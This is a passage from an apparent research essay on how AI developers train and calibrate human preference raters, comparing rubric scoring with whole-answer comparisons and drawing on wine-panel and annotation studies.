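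The third annotator's absence may also have hidden some of the remaining disagreement. That person used the ends of the scale much more than the others, giving 391 texts a 0 and 234 texts a 100. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake when evaluating a training session. If raters discuss the pairs they disagreed about most and then label those pairs again, their agreement will probably rise even if the discussion was useless.

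One of the Estonian annotators also suspected that the order of the texts had affected the ratings. After several subjective texts in a row, this person felt inclined to rate the next one as more objective. Fixed examples to look back at might reduce such drift, but Gailit and colleagues didn't test that.

Practice can make annotators more confident without making them agree. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues aimed at adolescents. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, attended a calibration session, labelled about 174 more, and then repeated the first 30.

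In the calibration session, the organizers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings, but deliberately used no dialogue as an example. Agreement between annotators went from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but the change was not statistically significant. The annotators' average certainty about their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, and the time they spent on each dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes.

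After the calibration session, the experts' agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while the others' stayed almost the same. A language model also predicted the labels on the other dialogues slightly better when its examples were labels made after the session. But the same annotators had made the labels it was predicting, also after the session, so the examples might have helped because they reflected the annotators' new habits, whether or not those habits were better.

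This result suggests that a developer shouldn't take raters' own sense of improvement as proof that calibration worked. Comparing it with the third round of the peer-review study doesn't establish that examples work where practice alone fails. The two tasks are too different, and the annotators of social influence also had written definitions and examples to consult while they worked.

### How developers choose and align preference raters

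To align preference raters before and during the work, AI developers test applicants, write detailed instructions, check labels against known answers and answer questions about hard cases. Each method can affect agreement for a different reason.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI selected the roughly 40 contractors it hired for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both tests, though they did not treat this as a strict cutoff. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which groups' sensitive content they felt able to recognize.

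The chosen contractors then received training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers. This group had not taken the screening test, and OpenAI did not use its labels to train models. Members of the second group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

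OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the difference doesn't show that screening made agreement worse. But it also gives no sign that choosing raters who matched the researchers made the raters agree more with each other.

Test items can catch carelessness more easily than differences in judgement. In a driving experiment reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of video clips to help improve a self-driving car. Two test pairs had an obvious answer, because one car drove normally while the other crashed into a guardrail or ran a red light. Of 259 participants, only 146 passed the checks, which required a strong and very confident preference for the good driving.

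A rater who prefers the car that crashes is probably not paying attention, but one who prefers the shorter of two good explanations may be attentive and simply have different priorities. A developer who used the pair of explanations as a test item would screen out raters on one side of a real disagreement.

Discussion can address differences in how people interpret the instructions. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how professional annotators prepared seven datasets for a project at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. For each dataset, all ten annotators first labelled about 50 items. The researchers collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items.

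After the same preparation, the annotators agreed much more on some tasks than on others. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting billing situations into 31 classes and 0.82 for identifying medical terms. It was only 0.45 for classifying social text and 0.39 for a judgement about privacy and disease, even though that judgement had just two options.

Ke and colleagues say that clarifying the rules ensures that any remaining disagreement comes from genuine difficulty. They don't give agreement figures from before the clarification, so we can't tell how much it helped. They also didn't test whether another round of questions would have helped more. A wine panel's leader would have the panellists rescore the same attributes until the scores stopped converging.

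These tasks also have more definite answers than many preference comparisons. For preference data, Lambert reports that developers and their suppliers agree on long instructions that cover unusual cases and priorities. The supplier then delivers the data in weekly batches, so the developer can correct problems as they appear. But as of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. The largest recent releases of preference data from a model developer are Nvidia's HelpSteer collections. Standard contracts with suppliers often forbid the buyer from publishing the results.

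Academic papers also leave out much of what a reader would need to judge the training. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published from 2018 to 2025. For 90.4% of tasks, the papers described how researchers recruited the annotators, and for 86.5% they described the annotators' expertise. They mentioned training for only 18.7% of tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%.

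Some of the other annotators may well have been trained. The figures are also approximate, since the model matched human-checked labels about 80% of the time in a test on 41 papers. Still, the gap makes it harder to learn from past practice. Papers were less likely to describe training and other quality controls when people judged the output of AI models than when they built a dataset, and judging output is closer to what preference raters do.

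### One video can shift preferences

Examples can change what people prefer as well as how they understand the instructions. In the driving experiment, Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an AI system's abilities affect the preferences they give. A sensible rater might choose a fast route along a cliff for a skilled driver but not for a clumsy one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws and safely overtook a slower vehicle. Another watched a video in which the car drifted across lanes and crashed into obstacles. A control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with faster driving in one clip and more cautious driving in the other.

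Each group had 46 participants after the checks and the random removal of a few people to make the groups equal. Those who saw the bad driving leaned more toward caution than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crashes is more cautious exceeds the chance of the opposite by 31 percentage points.

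Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear whether one video accounted for most of the effect. To reduce noise, the researchers analyzed only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for close calls, where raters most often disagree. Because the researchers compared average preferences, the experiment doesn't show whether watching the same video makes people agree more.

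Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the current system can do. They warn that a developer could select misleading examples to steer the labels. Anchor examples for chatbot answers carry a similar risk. If most of them show a chatbot making confident mistakes, raters may favor cautious answers even though they were never told to.

### A trial of shared anchor examples

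None of the experiments described here gives shared anchor examples to one group of preference raters, withholds them from a comparable group and then measures consensus in both. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Pulakos's four groups offer a good starting point, because they can separate the effects of two kinds of training:

| | No group discussion | Discussion of hard cases |
|---|---|---|
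| **No agreed labels** | Instructions and practice | Instructions, practice and discussion |
| **Anchor examples** | Instructions, practice and agreed labels with reasons | All of these |

The researchers would assign raters at random and give every group the same instructions, number of practice pairs and amount of time. Raters without anchor examples should read the same sample answers, but without the agreed labels or the reasons. Otherwise the two groups would also have different impressions of what the chatbot can do, and the driving experiment suggests such impressions can affect preferences.

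Raters who discuss cases together will influence each other, so the trial would need several separate discussion groups. With only one group, a single persuasive person could produce the whole effect. The researchers should also report results for everyone they assigned, including people who fail a test or leave, because dropping raters who disagree would raise agreement even if the training had no effect.

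Every rater would label some pairs before the training and different ones afterward. The researchers would assign pairs to the two sessions at random, because retesting raters on the most disputed pairs could show a false improvement. Some of the later pairs should cover kinds of question not used in training, since wine tasters' training may not carry over to unfamiliar products. In others, the shorter answer should be better, to identify raters who have learned from the examples only to favor long answers.

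The raters would also see some pairs again about a week later, in the opposite order and without being told. These blind repeats would show what kind of disagreement the training had reduced. Suppose the results looked like this:

| Invented result | Agreement with other raters | Agreement with own earlier choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor examples | 62% | 75% | 13 points |
| Anchor examples, case 1 | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
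| Anchor examples, case 2 | 70% | 83% | 13 points |

Consensus rises by eight points in both cases, so a developer who measured only consensus could not tell them apart. In case 1, raters are no steadier than before, but their lasting preferences have moved closer together. In case 2, raters have become steadier, but their lasting differences are about as large as before.

Even in case 1, the raters might have learned a common meaning for "helpful", or they might have adopted the priorities of whoever wrote the examples. Another group of raters could help separate these explanations. Their anchor examples would use the same definitions but rank concise answers above more thorough ones, the reverse of the original set. If the two groups then made opposite choices between short and thorough answers to new questions, the examples would have taught them their writer's priorities.

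The trial should also measure whether the labels get better. The researchers could plant factual errors in some answers and count how often raters prefer those answers. They could train a separate reward model on an equal number of labels from each group, then test how well each model predicts the choices of ordinary, untrained users. They could also compare the trained raters with a larger number of untrained raters hired for the same total cost, since a developer who skips the training can spend the money on more labels.

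## Scoring AI answers by criteria or comparing them as wholes

Wine panellists score attributes in the panel's lexicon, such as pepperiness and bitterness, rather than how good a wine is. The nearest equivalent for AI answers is a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with points, that a rater applies to one answer at a time. If raters disagree because "better" means something different to each of them, narrower questions might reduce the disagreement.

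A rubric combines the scores for its criteria into a total, so its author has to decide how much clarity makes up for an error. A lexicon doesn't require that decision, because a descriptive panel reports attributes such as pepper and bitterness separately.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Some developers use one general rubric for every question, and others write a new one for each. Suppose a developer writes a short rubric for explaining to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and a rater uses it to score the two earlier answers, A, which makes a loose comparison to a bath, and B, which uses the word "wavelength".

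| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses only words a ten-year-old would know | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compares light with something familiar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes a misleading statement | −2 each | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 |

Answer A wins by a point. Other rubrics replace the all-or-nothing points with ratings. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, have an AI model rate an answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average:

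score = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

Either way, the result depends on numbers that the author may have little basis for choosing. If the penalty for a misleading statement were 4 points instead of 2, answer B would win by 3 points to 2, even though nobody had changed their mind about either answer. With enough data, a developer could estimate the weights from people's choices, but many authors just pick them.

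A rubric can also leave out something that matters. The one above has no criterion for whether the answer would make a child curious, so a rater who thinks B is dull has nowhere to record that. A wine panel has the same problem when its lexicon lacks an attribute consumers care about.

A rater's overall impression can also affect the scores on individual criteria. A rater who likes answer A may decide that the bath comparison isn't really misleading, which saves A two points. The total then looks like the sum of four separate findings but partly repeats the rater's first impression. This is the halo effect that some employers train assessors to avoid. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that looked for it in the marking of written work.

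### Fifty-one lawyers use both methods

JudgmentBench is a set of 30 legal tasks used to compare rubric scoring with overall comparisons of answers. The tasks come from Harvey, a legal AI company, and include revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for a first client interview. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

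To find out which method works better, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality they already knew. Legal writing has no answer key, so they made one. They told an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write 50 versions of each answer at each of three levels, "intermediate", "good" and "excellent". The level applied to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The differences were deliberately subtle. When another AI model compared excellent answers with good ones, it picked the excellent one only 69% of the time.

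The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between the two methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. For a rubric task, a lawyer scored three answers, one from each level. For a comparison task, the lawyer saw all three possible pairs of answers and chose the better answer in each, with no ties allowed. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

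| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level answer came out ahead in a pair (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time for one judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Comparisons were better on every measure, but the rank correlations overstate the gap for any one lawyer. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently has a 67% chance of picking the higher level, the majority will pick it about 93% of the time. Pooling their choices therefore gives a nearly perfect ranking even though each lawyer's advantage is modest.

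Pooling helped much less with the rubrics. The average scores put the higher level first on 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on the two levels compared, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. More lawyers might not have helped, because averaging reduces only random error. If a rubric gives more points to the wrong answer, adding scores makes the wrong order more certain.

Harsh and lenient marking can't explain the rubrics' poor results, because each lawyer who scored a task scored an answer from all three levels.

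### How much of the advantage was length

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. So the lawyers weren't choosing by length alone, but length could still have helped them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by bringing back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the AI model rewrote the weaker one at the same quality setting. The weaker answer had been shorter than the excellent one, and the rewrite made it longer by about the same amount. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

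A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that doesn't, Q, both in percentage points:

wins before = 50 + Q + L

wins after = 50 + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers originally beat chance. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

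The model predicts that the excellent answer would win 57% of the time if both answers were equally long, which isn't much better than the rubrics' 54.2%. The comparison is loose, because nobody scored the rewritten answers with rubrics and an unusually large share of the 300 pairs had the widest gap in quality. Still, most of the advantage of comparing answers as wholes might disappear if length gave no clue to quality.

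Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, however. A longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they got longer. The model can't separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra words contain. In the original pairs, a bigger difference in length also didn't make lawyers more likely to choose the longer answer. They picked the higher level 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart.

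Length may have made the legal answers easier to compare, just as color may have made red wines easier to score. It may also explain some of the lawyers' speed, since a reader can see in a second or two which answer is longer.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

On any one criterion, two answers from different quality levels earned the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, it earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. If two memos both mention a filing deadline, a criterion about the deadline can't show that one explains it better.

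The researchers looked more closely at five of the rubrics, with 84 criteria in total. About 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities that the AI model had varied, but most of those were about completeness. As a result, an answer that took a firmer position or handled an ambiguity well may have earned little credit for it.

Deductions caused a different problem when an AI model, GPT-5.4, applied the rubrics. The better answers earned more points, but they also lost more:

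| Level of the answer | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers ended up last. The rubrics deducted points for each mistake, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. With the deductions removed, GPT-5.4's average scores put the excellent answer above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The lawyers' scores changed little, so the deductions don't explain why their rubric scores did badly.

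Scoring might have worked better with better rubrics. JudgmentBench tests the ones Harvey supplied, which weren't written to detect the six qualities in the experiment. Eight AI models also judged the answers both ways, and all eight recovered the order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the lawyers, but it could still depend on the rubrics or the differences in length, which were the same for the models.

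The study also measures how well each method recovers an order that the researchers constructed, which may not be the true order of quality. The study counted lawyers as wrong if they preferred a "good" answer to an "excellent" one, but they may have been right. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience picked the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Perhaps the senior lawyers were less careful or were less impressed by extra length.

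Because all six qualities rose and fell together, the lawyers rarely had to weigh one quality against another. Preference raters often do, for example when one answer is more accurate and the other more concise. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, but no lawyers, judge answers with mixed strengths, and comparisons kept about the same advantage over rubrics.

The study doesn't establish whether lawyers agreed more when comparing answers than when scoring them with a rubric. A lawyer's comparison matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, and the reliability of the rubric scores was 0.442, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The first is a percentage, uncorrected for chance, and mostly reflects judgements of different answers from the same levels. The second is a coefficient based on 206 cases in which more than one lawyer scored the identical answer. Only three such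 cases exist for comparisons. The Chinese painting specialists scored and compared the same works, so their results are better evidence that comparing can raise agreement, though the gain in kappa was modest.

### Agreement depends on the subject

People also agree more about some subjects than others, even when they are asked the same question. Lv and colleagues collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems and recruited 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree. Three of them chose the better report in each pair. Lv and colleagues asked them to consider usefulness, coherence, completeness and how well the report met the need behind the question, but each expert gave one overall verdict.

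Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, ranging from 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology down to 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. With two options and chance agreement of about 50%, two experts agreed on roughly 75% of pairs in law and 67% in the arts. The gap is moderate, and experts still disagreed on about a quarter of the law pairs.

Lv and colleagues think that experts agree more where they can verify what a report says, which seems plausible because a wrong statement about a statute is wrong no matter who judges it. But the law reports may also have differed more from each other in quality, or the experts may have known more about law. No expert appears to have judged the same pair twice, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the disagreement about the arts comes from lasting differences in taste.

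The researchers also deliberately made the task difficult by removing reports with evident factual errors or disorganized citations, then keeping the two best for each question. Without that filter, the experts would probably have agreed more, because in many pairs one report would have been obviously worse.

Agreement can be lower still when people judge an idea that nobody has tried yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to evaluate research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. A written guide described a 1 as comparable to typical AI output and a 5 as comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

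Researchers preferred the same proposal as members of the other pair 53% of the time before the discussion, which is close to chance, and 49% of the time afterward. For preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion may therefore have helped the confident researchers, but the evidence is weak because the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues turned these scores into a test for AI models by keeping 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The team estimates that experienced colleagues would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

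The 77% agreement figure comes from an unusual calculation. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues randomly drew a score for each from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The two scores could come from different people, and one harsh scorer could reverse the proposals' order. For the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe fairly clear-cut cases, so they overstate how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

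An AI model sorted the disagreements in recordings of the discussions by cause, which gives some idea of what a better rubric could fix. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. A rubric could settle those disagreements by setting the weights, although that would impose its author's priorities. The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would generalize. A rubric could include that question, but researchers would still have to rely on their own expectations to answer it.

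### Whether analysing a judgement changes it

Scoring by criteria assumes that people can take a judgement apart without altering it. Three psychology experiments suggest that they sometimes can't.

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students gave their preferences among brands of strawberry jam that experts had rated. Some students first analysed why they felt as they did. Their preferences agreed less with the experts' ratings than those of students who just tasted and judged.

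Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, in which 243 students chose college courses, is closer to using a rubric. Some students analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each kind of analysis. Someone who looks for reasons may base the choice on a feature that is easy to put into words but doesn't matter much. Someone who evaluates many attributes may find something good and something bad in every option, so the options start to look alike. The second explanation would fit the many ties in the lawyers' rubric scores, although two answers can also tie on a criterion because both satisfy it.

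Like the consumers who disagreed with olive oil experts, people who disagree with jam experts aren't necessarily wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself and that the new attitude could be better informed. They think analysis can still do harm because people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. For preference raters, any change can be a problem, because if ordinary users don't fill in a rubric before deciding whether they like an answer, raters who do may end up with different preferences from the users they represent.

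The third experiment tested memory for wine. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, recruited 107 adults in three groups:

- 39 novices, who drank red wine less than once a month
- 43 regular drinkers with little or no training
- 25 experts, who worked with wine or had taken several courses

Everyone tasted a red wine from an opaque cup. Some then spent four minutes describing it in as much detail as they could, while the others did a crossword. All of them then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. Their score was the rating for the right wine minus the average rating for the other three.

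Describing the wine made the regular drinkers significantly worse at recognizing it. Writing a description had almost no effect on the experts, and the novices may have improved slightly (p < 0.07). Melcher and Schooler had predicted that only the regular drinkers would get worse. Regular drinkers could recognize wines about as well as the experts, but they lacked the vocabulary to describe what they tasted. After writing a poor description, they seem to have relied on it instead of on their memory of the taste.

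The result is weaker than it sounds because the effect disappeared when the same people repeated the exercise with a second wine, and each comparison within a group involved only a few dozen people. The experts also differed from the regular drinkers in many ways besides vocabulary, so we can't tell whether their vocabulary protected them from the effect. Melcher and Schooler later trained people in an unfamiliar domain and reported in *Perceptual and conceptual training mediate the verbal overshadowing effect* that the effect depended on both kinds of training.

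A later study casts some doubt on the importance of vocabulary. In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016), 24 experts and 24 novices smelled wines and other things, and half of them also named the smells. The experts remembered the wines better than the novices, but experts who were good at naming smells didn't remember them any better. The study doesn't contradict the finding about regular drinkers, since it compared only experts and novices.

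If the finding carries over to text, the raters most at risk would be people who can recognize a good explanation but can't say what makes it good. Training them on a shared vocabulary might reduce the problem, as it may have done for the wine experts. Changing the order of the questions is less promising, because filling in the rubric first may change raters' overall preference, and if they give their preference first, they may adjust their rubric scores to fit it. But the three experiments used jam, college courses and wine, so an AI developer would have to test this on chatbot answers.

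### What rubrics offer that comparisons don't

A rubric leaves a record that other people can check. When answer A beats answer B by 4 points to 3, a developer can see that B lost points for the word "wavelength" and that A lost some for its bath comparison. If the developer thinks the rater was wrong about the bath, they can correct that score. A preference label records only that A won. The rubric scores may be less informative than they look if the rater's overall impression of an answer influenced them (a halo effect), but they still give an auditor specific judgments to examine.

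A rubric is also easier to reuse. An expert has to write it, and the 4.73 minutes in the lawyers' experiment doesn't include that time, but an AI model can then apply it to thousands of answers. This makes rubrics attractive as a source of training rewards, and some results are encouraging. Yang and colleagues cite Viswanathan and co-authors, who found that AI systems trained on checklists followed instructions better than systems trained with ordinary reward models. They also cite Gunjal and co-authors, who found that rubric rewards in medicine and science worked better than having a judge give each answer one overall rating.

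The choice of rubric seems to matter a lot. When Lv and colleagues used general rubrics written by people to choose between research reports, the choices matched the experts' majority verdict only 48.8% of the time. With rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question, they matched 60.8% of the time. Asking GPT-5 directly which report was better worked about as well, at 59.9%.

Lv and colleagues improved on this by training a smaller model to write rubrics. The model writes several rubrics for a question, and an AI judge uses each to score two reports that experts have already compared. A rubric earns a reward if it gives the higher score to the report the experts preferred, and a penalty if it doesn't. The model also gets smaller incentives to use the right format and write coherent criteria. After training, its rubrics gave the higher score to the experts' preferred report in 65.7% of new pairs.

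They describe this as close to the practical limit, because any two experts agreed only 71.4% of the time. But the limit could be much higher, because the rubrics have to match the majority of three experts, which is more consistent than any one expert. If all pairs of reports were equally difficult, two experts who agree 71.4% of the time would each pick the better report about 83% of the time, and a perfect rubric would match the majority about 92% of the time. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on all the rest.

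The learned rubrics also worked well as rewards. Lv and colleagues trained an AI research system to write reports that scored highly on them, then tested it on a public set of 100 research questions:

| Rewards used in training | Overall score on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 41.8 |
| General rubrics written by people | 42.9 |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 for each question | 43.4 |
| Rubrics from the model trained on experts' choices | 49.3 |

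General rubrics barely helped, while the learned ones added 7.5 points. AI judges scored the test on qualities such as depth and readability, so some of the gain could come from learning what AI judges score highly. The experiment also didn't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same experts' choices, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from splitting quality into criteria or from using several thousand expert comparisons, which the general rubrics and GPT-5 didn't use.

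## When more agreement makes preference labels worse

Training can make raters agree more by reducing their mistakes or by leading them to replace their own preferences with a convention, so a higher agreement rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer a detailed answer to a question and 40% prefer a short one. If the raters are a fair sample of users, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the detailed answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points ahead. The developer then shows the raters anchor examples in which the detailed answer always wins, until 95% of them choose detail. The gap grows to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the reward model predicts a nearly unanimous preference for detail, although 40% of users still prefer the short answer. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 52% to 90.5%, so the developer's quality check shows a big improvement.

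A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would write the detailed answer with either gap, since even a 0.41-point lead is enough. The inflated gap matters more when detail has to be weighed against another quality, such as clarity. If the detailed answer also has a confusing passage that lowers its score by 1 point, it loses by 0.59 points with the original gap but wins by 1.94 with the inflated one.

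The same 60% could also come from carelessness. Suppose 80% of raters prefer detail, but each rater mistakenly picks the answer they like less in a third of comparisons. The detailed answer then gets 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the choices. Rater training that removed only these mistakes would raise its share to 80% and the gap to 1.39, and improve the labels. Blind repeats could distinguish the two cases, because raters this careless would repeat their own choice only 56% of the time.

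Real preference data probably contain plenty of disagreement from both taste and rater error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets and found that raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and errors in the answers were a factor in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking or retesting the raters, and careless raters will also disagree about answers that happen to differ in length.

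### What the raters are there to do

Whether a developer should want 95% agreement depends on why it hired raters. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters that call for different treatment.

Raters may apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. If a company wants its chatbot to sound neutral instead of excited, the raters' job is to choose as the company would, and the company can overrule them when they don't. OpenAI screened InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its own researchers, which fits this role.

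Raters may instead provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, or about what a community thinks, such as whether repeating a rude word from a popular song is offensive. Knowledgeable people should agree on the dose, but there is no reason to expect them to agree on whether the word is offensive. In that case, the labels should measure how opinion is divided.

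Finally, raters may have authority as representatives of the public, like a small legislature. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the decision to decline needs democratic input. Representatives have authority because of who they are, so a developer who selects them for agreement, calibrates them with worked examples or overrules them takes away the independence their authority depends on.

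| Role | Example of a labelling task | Are shared anchor examples appropriate? | Are agreement checks appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | Which answer has the tone we want? | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose correct? | Yes, to teach raters how to check a dose | Yes, if raters judge independently |
| Evidence about public opinion | Is this word offensive? | Only to explain the question | No |
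| Authority as representatives | Should the chatbot answer or decline? | No | No |

The tasks and the last column follow Coyne, except for the condition about independence. That condition matters because agreement is evidence of a fact only if the raters could have disagreed. If an anchor example contains the wrong dose, the raters who learned from it may all make the same mistake, and they would agree only because they saw the same example.

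By this scheme, the developer who trained raters to favor detail may have done nothing wrong. If detailed answers are its house style, 95% is a success. But the developer would be wrong to then describe the labels as what users prefer. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make responsibility for a chatbot's behavior seem to pass from the developer to the raters.

Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne notes that a rater told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. In 2022, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, but it also discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. Coyne thinks these discussions made the raters' judgement less independent, though they may have been necessary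 in practice.

The authority role is the hardest to find in practice because it requires a random or representative sample of the public. A workforce that a supplier has recruited and tested is neither random nor representative. Some tasks also fit several roles. For example, Coyne gives the developer the final say on tone but accepts that raters may know more about what customers like.

### Guidelines that prescribe and guidelines that record

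In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a simpler distinction, between guidelines that prescribe one view and guidelines that record many. They call the second kind "descriptive", which is confusing because wine tasting uses the same word differently. A descriptive wine panel is prescriptive in their sense, since everyone on it has to mean the same thing by "black pepper".

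They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, which 60 people labelled as hateful or not. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each set of instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

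Asking people to apply criteria made no difference unless they had detailed guidelines. People given only a short definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as people asked for their feelings, so they were probably still using their own views.

The rise from 0.15 to 0.78 is larger than any gain from training in the studies of essay markers and annotators. It shows how thoroughly a detailed standard can replace personal views. That helps a company enforce a content policy, but it makes the labels less useful for learning what people find hateful. A kappa of 0.78 also doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech well, because different guidelines might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

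Recording many views is expensive because a researcher needs dozens or even hundreds of people from a population to estimate how it would split over one item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected judgements from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts.

### Trained taste and public taste

Wine research gives some idea of how much a trained group's preferences can differ from other people's. Francis and Williamson (2015), in *Understanding wine consumers*, compared quality scores from 64 winemakers with liking scores from 203 consumers for ten Australian red wines. The correlation was 0.21 and was not statistically significant. With only ten wines, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the result is weak evidence that the two groups' tastes are unrelated, but it does show that nobody should assume they match.

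In *Judging wine quality*, Hopfer and Heymann (2014) had consumers, wine experts and a descriptive panel evaluate a larger set of wines, 27 Cabernet Sauvignons from a California State Fair competition. The researchers had picked a top-scoring, a middling and a bottom-scoring wine from each of nine regions, according to Wines & Vines' *How Useful Is a Wine Expert's Opinion?* The 28 experts agreed more with one another about which wines they liked than the 174 consumers did, and their quality ratings were similar to those of the competition judges. Each of the 27 wines got a high quality rating from at least one consumer and a low one from another. For some groups of consumers, liking did not correlate with the competition scores.

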